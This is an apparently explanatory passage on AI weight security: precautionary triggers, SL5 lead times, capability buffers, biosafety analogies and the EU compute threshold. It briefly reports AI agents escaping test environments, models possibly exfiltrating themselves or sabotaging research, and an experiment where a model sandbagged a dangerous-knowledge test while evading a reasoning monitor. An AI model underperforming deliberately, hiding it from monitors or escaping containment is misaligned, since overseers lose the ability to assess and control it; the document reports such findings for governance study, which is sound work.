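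Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the August decision as "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asked whether the decision had come too late, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards in those tests, and the escapes are not evidence that Astra's weights were in danger. But they show that the company's containment was already failing with less capable models, and a rule that depends on the next model's capability would not have corrected this failure.

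### How long the doubt lasted

Compared with this rule, waiting for proof delays tighter security by the time it takes to resolve the first serious doubt. For Astra, the delay would have been 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, leaving a model that could break into well-defended systems under weaker protection during that time.

The doubt persists in biology. In a February 2026 statement reposted by MarketNews, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It said some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it was substantially uncertain whether they had crossed them. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent. More than a year later, it was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its assessment.

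Cyber capability is easier to determine than biological capability because a developer can let a model attack real software in a sealed laboratory. No test for biological weapons is both as direct and as safe, so the cannot-rule-out rule matters most for biology. Under this rule, several generations of models have had stronger protection for more than a year, and nobody knows whether they needed it. Astra is the only one of the three cases whose outcome supports the rule. The two biological cases cannot count as successes or false alarms until someone establishes whether the models needed the protection.

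OpenAI's scoring of Astra shows how far the burden of proof has moved toward showing that a model is safe. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about making biological threats, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions, and a model may know answers it refuses to give. When OpenAI allowed for this by counting every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the warning mark.

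### Whether the rule ends up always firing

A natural objection is that no one can prove a sufficiently capable model safe, so the rule must eventually apply to every new model. The developer might as well then skip the tests and use the same high level of security for all of them.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. Such results can show that a model is dangerous but can't strictly show that it isn't. Deliberate underperformance makes the problem worse. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with close to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if a model attempted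 it. Astra was following instructions, but the result still weakens any argument for a model's safety that relies on a low score.

Anthropic met the same difficulty with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it had become harder to rule out with confidence that the model had done so.

So far, however, the rule has not always led to escalation. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable relative of Opus 4, because its gains did not approach the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 for Opus 4. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology after the model missed the mark on all four current tests. On one, predicting how well altered virus shells will assemble, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. A developer can thus be unable to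 rule out one level of danger and still have reasonable grounds for ruling out the next. Those grounds are tentative, though, because OpenAI called its marks preliminary and set them with the help of outside experts' opinions, and a different panel might have set them lower.

The break-even rule suggests that, for this decision, "ruling out" danger should mean being able to argue that its probability is below the level at which raising security early becomes worthwhile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that level was 5%. If "ruling out" meant reducing the probability to zero, the objection would be correct and the rule would always require escalation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a probability to its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt was enough.

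Defenders of the rule can also say that its measures are provisional. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2, and OpenAI said that new studies might change its view on biology. This makes a false alarm less burdensome, since a developer can switch off a classifier or relax an approval procedure. But neither company has withdrawn its biological safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that since February 2026 Anthropic has committed to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Withdrawing the measures is hard because a developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, and its inability to show that is why it adopted them.

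The Astra case suggests that developers can keep working on a dangerous model once it is adequately protected. OpenAI restarted its largest training run when the new security requirements were in place, and four days later it confirmed that the model was as dangerous as it had feared. This did not stop the work again, because the rule requires adequate protection and does not forbid the model. If the rule applies to every leading model from now on, developers can still build and release those models, but their security costs will be permanently higher. The extra cost may be justified if most of the models really are near a threshold.

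Escalating when danger can no longer be ruled out works only if the required protection can be ready soon after the doubt arises. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 on the day it released Opus 4 because it had begun preparing after the previous model. OpenAI tightened much of Astra's security after the doubt arose, which delayed its own research for weeks. Some SL5 measures could take years, so a developer that waited for doubt before starting them would have to stop for that long or continue with weights it could not protect.

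## Start early because strong security takes years to build

Because the strongest protections take so long to build, some people think a developer should first estimate when a dangerous model might plausibly exist. It should then count back by the time the protections take to build and start work at that point, even if its current models test as harmless.

A developer should usually count back from a date earlier than its best guess of when a dangerous model will arrive. Suppose its break-even probability of danger is 5%, as in the earlier example, and its forecasters see a 5% chance of a dangerous model by January 2028 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If the security takes 15 months to build, the developer should start in October 2026, so that the security is ready when the risk reaches break-even. If it counted back from January 2030 instead, it would start in October 2028. By then the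 risk would have been above break-even for nine months, and the new protection would still be 15 months away.

### What a developer cannot add late

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, works on the security measures with the longest lead times. Its members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the group's preliminary draft, concentrates on requirements that a developer has to plan years ahead because it cannot retrofit them once the need is urgent.

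Buildings are the clearest example. Computers give off faint signals that a nearby attacker can pick up, so SL5 calls for shielded racks, radio shielding and conditioned power supplies. It also calls for entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. The draft takes these rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms where people handle secret information. A company already running its machines in an ordinary data centre would have to rebuild much of it or move.

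Chips require even more foresight because the developer does not design most of them. Thiergart and colleagues want the specialised chips that run AI models to decrypt the weights only inside the chip itself. An intruder who controlled the host computer, tapped the cables or obtained the hardware would then get no usable weights. Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers generally do not plan for physical attacks. These features take years to develop, and an AI developer can influence them only before the chipmaker settles the design. The developer might avoid the wait by running only programs it has checked for leaks, separately and in combination, but this would complicate its own systems.

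Vetting staff is the third task that takes a long time. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Vetting for the upper levels includes interviews with the employee and with people who know them. A company needs time to set up such a programme and to replace anyone who fails or refuses the checks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people thoroughly enough to protect against the most capable states. A developer may therefore need government help or even new legal powers, which would add to the delay.

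The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its main concern is a company close to fully automating AI research, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If those dates hold, even an effort that began in 2025 could finish after automated researchers arrive.

### Preparing a measure and switching it on

The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, but does not ask them to work under SL5 conditions now. A developer would prepare by building the shielded hall, obtaining the right chips and vetting the staff. It would then activate SL5 by moving the weights into the hall, cutting the outside connections and enforcing the limits on who may enter and what code may run.

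Most of the harm that critics attribute to early security comes from activating the measures, not building them. An empty shielded hall costs money, but it does not stop a researcher from inspecting a model's weights. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, makes this argument for a US government programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo thinks having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress.

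The break-even rule can be split to match. Let *K* be the cost of preparing and *A* the cost of switching the measures on. The developer pays *K* whatever happens. If the model proves dangerous, which has probability *p*, the developer also pays *A* and avoids a loss of *r* × *L*. Preparing is worthwhile when

*p* > *K* / (*r* × *L* − *A*).

In the earlier example, early security cost $50 million and prevented half of a $2,000 million loss. If preparation costs $10 million and activation costs $40 million, the break-even probability for preparing is 10 / (1,000 − 40), or about 1%, compared with 5% for doing everything at once. If preparation costs $40 million and activation $10 million, it is about 4%, so separating the two steps gains little. SL5 may be closer to the second case, since buildings, chips and vetted staff are expensive before anyone uses them. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale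 SL5 data centres in the tens of billions of dollars.

The calculation also assumes that the developer will recognise the danger in time to switch the measures on and will not switch them on for a harmless model. Lead time therefore determines when to start building the measures, but the developer still needs a separate rule for when to switch them on. The cannot-rule-out rule could work, provided the developer becomes unable to rule out the danger at least six months before it arises.

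A company may agree that it should start early and still not build strong security. Nevo points out that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that a company that invests heavily on its own falls behind rivals that do not. He therefore wants the government to pay for much of the work, beginning with small prototype sites that can run models but not train them. These sites would test the designs and could also house a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it was critical.

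### How large the safety buffer has to be

A developer that tracks its models' capability can express lead time as a safety buffer. Suppose capability, on some measure, grows by a factor of *g* every year, and the developer starts building when its best model is a factor of *b* below the threshold. After *t* years its models have improved by *g*^*t*, so they reach the threshold when *g*^*t* = *b*. If building and testing the security takes *T* years, it will be ready in time only if

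*b* ≥ *g*^*T*.

Anthropic gives example figures for *g* in a footnote to the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It describes a hypothetical year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power for training and its methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9× increase. If the rate of progress doubles, the developer makes two years' worth of gains in one, so the yearly factor becomes 9 × 9, or 81×. Anthropic offered these figures as an illustration, not an estimate of its own progress. The faster case still matters because, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expects from future models.

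| Lead time | Buffer needed at 9× a year | Buffer needed at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 15 months | About 16× | 243× |
| 24 months | 81× | 6,561× |

The required buffer grows exponentially with lead time. If the rate of progress doubles, the developer has to square the buffer to keep the same warning time. If it leaves the buffer unchanged, its warning time halves.

The bottom row also shows where buffers stop being useful. A trigger set 6,561× below the threshold fires for any model that is within two years of being dangerous at the faster rate. If a developer thinks danger is plausibly two years away and its security takes two years to build, it should already be building that security and doesn't need a capability test to decide when to start.

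The buffers are much smaller for the six months that the Task Force allows for activation. A developer that has finished its preparations could wait to activate the stronger security until its models were 3× below the threshold at the slower rate, or 9× at the faster one.

### Effective compute and the 6× buffer

Anthropic once had a buffer of this kind. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), it aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model was still 6× below the level of real concern, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique. For example, a model trained with three times the computing power of its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute.

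Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so Anthropic proposed inferring it from how capability changes with scale, for example from a model's loss on unseen text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers know roughly how loss falls as computing power rises, so they can convert a lower loss into how much training with older methods would have produced it.

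Anthropic planned to run the tests after every 4× increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely while staff ran them. If a test gave a warning before the next level of security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

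A 6× buffer lasts about 9.8 months if growth is 9× a year and about 4.9 months if it is 81× a year. These are the best cases, in which a model sets off a test as soon as it enters the buffer. A model could instead fall just short of setting off the test and then gain another 4× before the next one. That would leave only 1.5× of the buffer, or about 2.2 months at the slower rate and 1.1 months at the faster. Testing every three months would usually catch the model sooner. With steady growth, the wait between tests would shorten the warning by at most three months, leaving at least 6.8 months at the slower rate or 1.9 months at the faster.

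None of these periods is long enough for a 15-month security project, and Anthropic did not design the buffer to cover one. The 6× buffer was meant to keep the company from overshooting a threshold between tests. Anthropic promised to pause if its security was not ready, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to. A developer can always pause instead of relying on a buffer. But at the rates above, a developer that had not started a 15-month project before the alarm might have to pause for five to ten months or longer to finish it.

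Effective compute has become harder to interpret since 2023 because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss is useful for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect anything the model learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. A developer that measured its buffer by pretraining loss would have recorded almost no change between the two.

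The idea of a buffer still holds, because the 2023 policy allowed for other measures of capability. But a developer needs a measure that captures all of training, and should expect some gains without a large new pretraining run.

### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that each model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. The figure had described the point at which those tests were supposed to trigger, so without fixed tests there was no specific score to apply it to.

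A precise multiple is also hard to justify. To know that a test triggers 6× early, staff have to know how much more effective compute separates a model that just passes the test from one that could really help someone make a weapon, and nobody had observed a model of the second kind. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that no one could put an upper limit on what a generative model can do. It expected that some tests might prove overly conservative, in which case it would write new ones. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

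After the change, the buffer reflects more accurately what testers know, but it is harder to use for scheduling security work. A manager can work out whether 6× leaves enough time for a 15-month project, but "sufficiently far" could mean far enough to finish the project, or only far enough that the current model is safe under current protections.

Google DeepMind has set its margin in test scores, which avoids converting capability into computing power. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2025, uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are scores chosen to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Like Anthropic's 6× margin, such a threshold covers the interval between tests but does not automatically allow for the time needed to build security. If a developer tests every three months and its security takes 15 months to build,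 an alert that gives three months' warning comes a year too late.

A short warning is less of a problem if the developer plans only modest security. Nevo notes that DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. A developer can reach SL2 much faster than SL5, but RAND did not expect SL2 to stop organised criminals or insiders. Aiming too low can make a developer's schedule look comfortable, but the relevant lead time is how long it takes to build the protection the model needs.

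### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time.

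Some news reports, such as Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six-week pretraining delay as a delay to a model's public release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The pretraining delay is the better example of acting on lead time because, unlike those measures, it concerns a model that does not exist yet.

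Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 at launch, when the weights already existed. If the new security is ready in January, before pretraining begins, it will protect the next model's weights from the first day. Test results for that model could not have prompted the decision, because the model did not exist yet.

Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. In the summer, by contrast, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

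Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the arithmetic above, effective compute grows in six weeks by about 1.3× at the slower rate and 1.7× at the faster, so the delay is equivalent to a buffer of that size. Six weeks may be enough time to restrict access further or lower a limit on outgoing data, but it is far too short to build a shielded facility or change the design of a chip.

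The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, thought the delay would achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought the group's model slightly understated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use them in the run when it starts. Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, a trial rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. He estimated that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

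Lifland's estimate concerns when dangerous AI arrives, but the main purpose of Anthropic's delay was to give one model's weights better protection from the start. A six-week delay can achieve that even if the model is just as capable when it appears. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the length of the delay may depend on the security work.

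For slower projects, however, the criticism is sound. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, a team that needs two years to prepare for SL5 has gained only that much time. A pause can make up for a short delay in security work, but a company in a close race is unlikely to pause for years. The Task Force therefore wants the slow work to begin before anyone needs it.

Outsiders also had trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post reprinting the announcement, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false pause, but neither offered evidence. The suspicion would be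 easier to settle if Anthropic had said in advance what level of security the run required, because people could then ask whether it had been reached.

### The risk of building the wrong thing

The opposite objection is that building early commits a developer to a design before it knows what it needs. A shielded building or a chip design is hard to change, and it may be wrong for the attackers and training methods the developer faces three years later. In the break-even rule, a mistaken design lowers *r*, the share of the loss that the security prevents, after the developer has already spent the money.

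The SL5 draft illustrates a risk of starting early, although it does not present this as a case against doing so. It proposes keeping the weights in sealed enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Training one model across several distant sites involves exchanging large amounts of data between them, and the draft concedes that such training may be infeasible under this rule. As a speculative alternative, it suggests carrying updates between sites once a day. It also leaves open whether long-distance connections can be secured well enough against the strongest states to relax the rule. A company could therefore build one huge site to satisfy the draft and later find that it had no need to, or spread its computers across the country and find that it cannot meet SL5 at all.

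The threats a developer wants to guard against also affect which parts of ICD 705 apply to its building. It may want only to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also to prevent sabotage, the theft of research ideas and dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. The first draft includes no measures designed specifically to stop a model from copying itself out or sabotaging research, though many defences against spies would help. Models from several companies escaped from their test environments in the summer after the draft appeared, so developers may already want more protection than it offers.

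Given these uncertainties, it makes sense to spend first on work that is useful under many designs. Vetting procedures, an inventory of software and detailed talks with chipmakers remain useful if the floor plan changes, and Nevo's small prototypes would expose some mistakes before anyone pays for a full-scale site. But chipmakers need definite requirements, and a shielded hall needs a definite size and location. A developer that waits until every design question is settled will still be late, because the long lead time for this work will only begin then.

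## Set the level by the kind of system, as biosafety does

Builders and chipmakers could start work sooner if someone had already decided what security a whole class of AI models needs. Similarly, laboratories that handle microbes set the containment for an experiment before it begins, based on what they know about the organism and the planned work.

### How a laboratory arrives at its level

The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). CDC describes it as advisory. The guide recommends a procedure for working out precautions rather than trying to list every combination of risk and precaution.

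A laboratory starts with the organism, or agent. Biologists sort agents into four risk groups. Group 1 agents do not normally make healthy adults ill. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 and Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease, but for Group 4 there is usually no vaccine or treatment.

The laboratory then considers the planned procedures, because the same agent can be almost harmless in one and dangerous in another. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives examples for an agent that infects at a low dose, spreads through the air and responds to treatment. Analysing genetic material in an inactivated sample carries a very low risk. Growing the agent on solid plates to see which antibiotics work carries a medium risk, and growing more than ten litres of it for animals to inhale carries a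 high risk.

The laboratory assesses risk by combining the likelihood of an exposure or release with the severity of the consequences. On WHO's scale, an unlikely exposure with moderate consequences is a low risk, and a likely one with severe consequences is a very high risk. Staff skill affects the likelihood, since human factors caused most of the recent laboratory infections that WHO cites.

The assessment leads to one of four biosafety levels. According to NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*, the level typically matches the number of the agent's risk group, but the assessment can raise it, and the rules for some kinds of experiment allow a lower one. A biosafety professional and a local committee review the choice before work starts. Under NIH's rules for genetically engineered organisms, the committee can require stricter containment on its own authority,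 but it needs NIH's approval to go below the minimum.

The laboratory repeats the assessment regularly. WHO considers a yearly review typically enough, with an extra review after an accident, a change of staff or procedure, or new information about the agent.

The table draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the American manual by the biosafety association ABSA International. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, as in RAND's scale for AI security.

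| Level | Agents it suits | Example | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, decontaminated surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Agents of human disease that pose a moderate risk | *Salmonella* | Limited access; ventilated safety cabinets for work that may splash or spray |
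| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two self-closing doors in a row; air that flows into the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous, often fatal agents with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Airlocks, sealed rooms, air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out |

ABSA International also lists relatives of these dangerous agents under BSL-4, the strictest containment level, when their risk of transmission is unknown.

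### A new virus in 2020

The early weeks of COVID-19 show how laboratories handle an agent they know little about. In guidance published on 17 January 2020, the CDC said it did not fully understand how dangerous the new coronavirus was or how it spread. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) allowed laboratories to examine inactivated samples at BSL-2. They could also run diagnostic tests on samples that might still be infectious if they worked inside a safety cabinet and did not grow the virus. The CDC recommended against growing it at all for the time being.

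By 12 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) was prepared to let some laboratories grow the new coronavirus. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) kept ordinary diagnostic work at BSL-2 and put virus cultures and experiments on infected animals at BSL-3. It called for a separate assessment of experiments that might produce a more dangerous or drug-resistant virus, such as infecting cells with two coronaviruses at once or growing the virus in the presence of antiviral drugs.

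Much of the available evidence came from related viruses. *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2003) had also put cultures of the first SARS virus at BSL-3. WHO reasoned that disinfectants that worked on similar viruses would probably work on the new one, because it was genetically comparable to the virus that causes MERS, another severe coronavirus disease. NIH later told local committees to begin their assessments by treating the new virus as a Group 3 agent, citing the outbreak, the virus's unknown properties and the data available at the time.

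The strict default still allowed the most urgent work. Hospitals could test patients for the virus without a BSL-3 laboratory because the required biosafety level depended on the procedure as well as the pathogen.

Almost five years later, in December 2024, the CDC lowered its recommended minimum for growing the virus to BSL-2, as its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) records, and NIH moved the virus to Group 2. A working group from several government agencies had reviewed what scientists had learned about the virus, how much immunity the population had and which medical countermeasures were available. But the first SARS virus and the MERS virus stayed in Group 3, and the CDC warned laboratories not to apply the new guidance to other coronaviruses.

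Local committees then made their own decisions. UCLA requires BSL-2 with extra precautions for work on the virus in cells, and the animal version of BSL-2 for infected animals. ISMMS (2025), the medical school at Mount Sinai in New York, adopted the same level for cells but kept live animals at the animal version of BSL-3. It also required laboratories to sequence their stocks before moving them out of BSL-3, to check for contamination by other agents.

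The downgrade does not show that the original level was too strict. In early 2020 nobody had a vaccine and almost nobody was immune, so an escape from a laboratory in a city without the disease could have started an outbreak. By 2024 the same escape would have mattered much less. Authorities set the strict level within weeks but took years to remove it, which was probably longer than necessary, because vaccines had been widely available in the United States since 2021.

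### Why WHO stopped relying on fixed levels

WHO has moved away from biosafety levels. Earlier editions of its manual classified agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. In the 2020 edition, WHO wrote that this had led people to believe that an agent's risk group directly determined the level of the laboratory, and to give too little weight to the procedure and the competence of the people doing it.

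WHO replaced the four levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents, and are enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. If the assessment shows that the core requirements would leave too much risk, a laboratory adds "heightened control measures" that address the particular problem, such as a safety cabinet for a procedure that produces a fine spray. A very small amount of work, such as experiments on an agent that has been eradicated everywhere else, needs maximum containment. International experts need to study each of these cases individually, so WHO does not give a single set of requirements for them.

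Cost was part of the reason. A laboratory that buys every feature of a biosafety level may spend money on equipment its work does not need, and poorer countries may then be unable to run a laboratory at all. When it published the manual, WHO cited COVID-19 as a good example of matching precautions to the task, because people were running rapid tests outside laboratories while others isolated the virus under much stricter conditions.

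WHO still sets minimum precautions before work begins. If a laboratory has too little information for a full assessment, it should treat all the material as potentially infectious and ask for data on the patient, the outbreak and the place the sample came from. Case-by-case assessment adjusts the precautions above that minimum, so a person who suspects danger still does not have to prove it.

### The case for a default in AI

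Applied to AI, this approach would set a security level for every model of a certain kind, such as every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power. Its main advantage is that the protection can be in place when the weights first exist, because a developer knows roughly how large a model will be before training it.

A default also makes ambiguous test results less of a problem, because nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous or argue over whether it is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. An outsider can check a developer's computing records more easily than its judgement about a bioweapons test, and a manager who wants to release a product has less room to interpret the rule. If every developer has to follow the rule, a cautious company falls less far behind its rivals.

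Spreading the cost over several models makes early security easier to justify. In the earlier example with invented numbers, security that cost $50 million had a break-even probability of 5%. Suppose the same security protects five models in turn, each with its own chance of causing the same loss. The cost per model falls to $10 million and the break-even probability to 1%. The saving is smaller in practice, because strict security slows research on every model it covers. But a shielded building or a vetted security team can still protect one model after another, and a developer that decides separately for each model may overlook that benefit.

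The drawback is that some harmless models get protection they do not need. Supporters can answer that a regulator or developer can lower the default level as evidence arrives. The coronavirus guidance supports this answer, although it also suggests that lowering the level may take years.

### The EU's compute threshold

The nearest existing counterpart is a rule in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception.

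A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25,

which is just over the threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

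The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for such a model and its physical infrastructure. More specific requirements appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance. A company that signs it must define which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. That minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The Code's measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device and location that holds them, and restricting who can reach them.

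These duties have applied since August 2025 and cover a model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. Under the Code, a company may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable, and may stop applying them once it has published or securely deleted the weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, much as those who favor judging models by marginal risk would want.

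The EU's threshold therefore works more like a risk group than a biosafety level. It identifies the models that need protection before anyone has tested them, but each developer chooses its own security goal above the minimum, so two companies with similar models could choose different goals. The Code also does not guarantee full protection from the first day of training, since a company can argue that a half-trained model does not need it yet.

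Computing power is also an imperfect sign of danger. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of progress, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. A small model trained mainly on biological data might be dangerous with even less computing power. A single threshold also puts all the leading models into one class, so developers cannot use it to decide when to move from SL3 to SL4.

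The Commission can correct for some of this by changing the threshold or by designating a model below it as a systemic risk. But someone has to test what a model can do to find one that should be designated, and the default was supposed to make such tests less important.

### What Anthropic borrowed in 2023

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. As in biosafety, each level mainly referred to a set of precautions, although people also used the levels to label models. Each level added precautions to those of the level below.

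Anthropic's policy used graded levels of precaution, as biosafety does, but it assigned only the lowest level, ASL-1, by the kind of system. ASL-1 required no precautions and covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only played chess. To decide whether a model belonged in ASL-2 or ASL-3, Anthropic tested what the model could do.

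Anthropic acknowledged that the strictest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas its higher AI Safety Levels would cover systems that nobody had built. It expected to start acting on parts of the policy before it could specify others. It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also contrasted the "relatively stable" biosafety system with its own, which it expected to revise quickly and has since rewritten more than once.

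The policy did allow something like the coronavirus downgrade. A model that needed ASL-3 could later drop to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. But Anthropic did not count information made available by other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could have used its rivals' carelessness to justify its own. This is stricter than the EU's Code, which has an exemption for surpassed models. That exemption makes more sense for security against theft than for limits on what users can do.

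In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh considered it a serious flaw that Anthropic's levels had no defined top, unlike biosafety levels, which stop at 4. A developer could postpone difficult precautions to a level it had not yet written, and levels without a top might suggest that safety measures can always keep up with capability. Kasirzadeh also worried that developers might place a dangerous model too low, and proposed tying their financial obligations to how accurately they classify models. For the higher levels, Kasirzadeh wanted a larger safety buffer and the burden of proof to fall on whoever claims that a system is safe.

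Setting a default security level for each class of system would partly answer the first complaint, because a regulator or developer has to define a level before assigning systems to it. But defining the highest level too early is risky, just as the shielded buildings may turn out to have the wrong design.

### Where the analogy is weakest

In 2020 biosafety experts could reason about the new coronavirus from SARS and MERS. AI developers can reason from earlier models in the same way, as Anthropic did when it decided to protect the successor to Claude Sonnet 3.7 before testing it. But developers build each new model to do things the last one could not, so the earlier model's record is most likely to mislead on the abilities that matter. Developers also have less data. WHO's assessment uses quantities such as the dose that causes infection and the number of people one patient infects, but no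 confirmed theft has provided a comparable measure of what criminals do with a stolen model.

Viruses and models can change after they are classified. NIH tells biosafety committees to consider both the agent an experiment starts with and how the experiment will modify it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023, when it placed a model in ASL-3 if further training could make the model dangerous for less than 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of further training. But a biosafety committee reviews modifications that its own scientists have planned, while a developer has to guess what a thief will do years later with methods that may not exist yet.

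A larger difference is that biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents. WHO reserves "biosafety" for preventing unintentional exposure and release, and uses "biosecurity" for preventing theft and misuse. Unlike a virus, a thief looks for the weakest part of a building. Inward airflow reduces the chance of an escape whenever it works, but a new lock may lead an intruder to bribe an employee instead. Thieves may also be more interested in a harmless but commercially valuable model than in a dangerous one, so developers who set the level by danger alone can misjudge how much protection a model needs.

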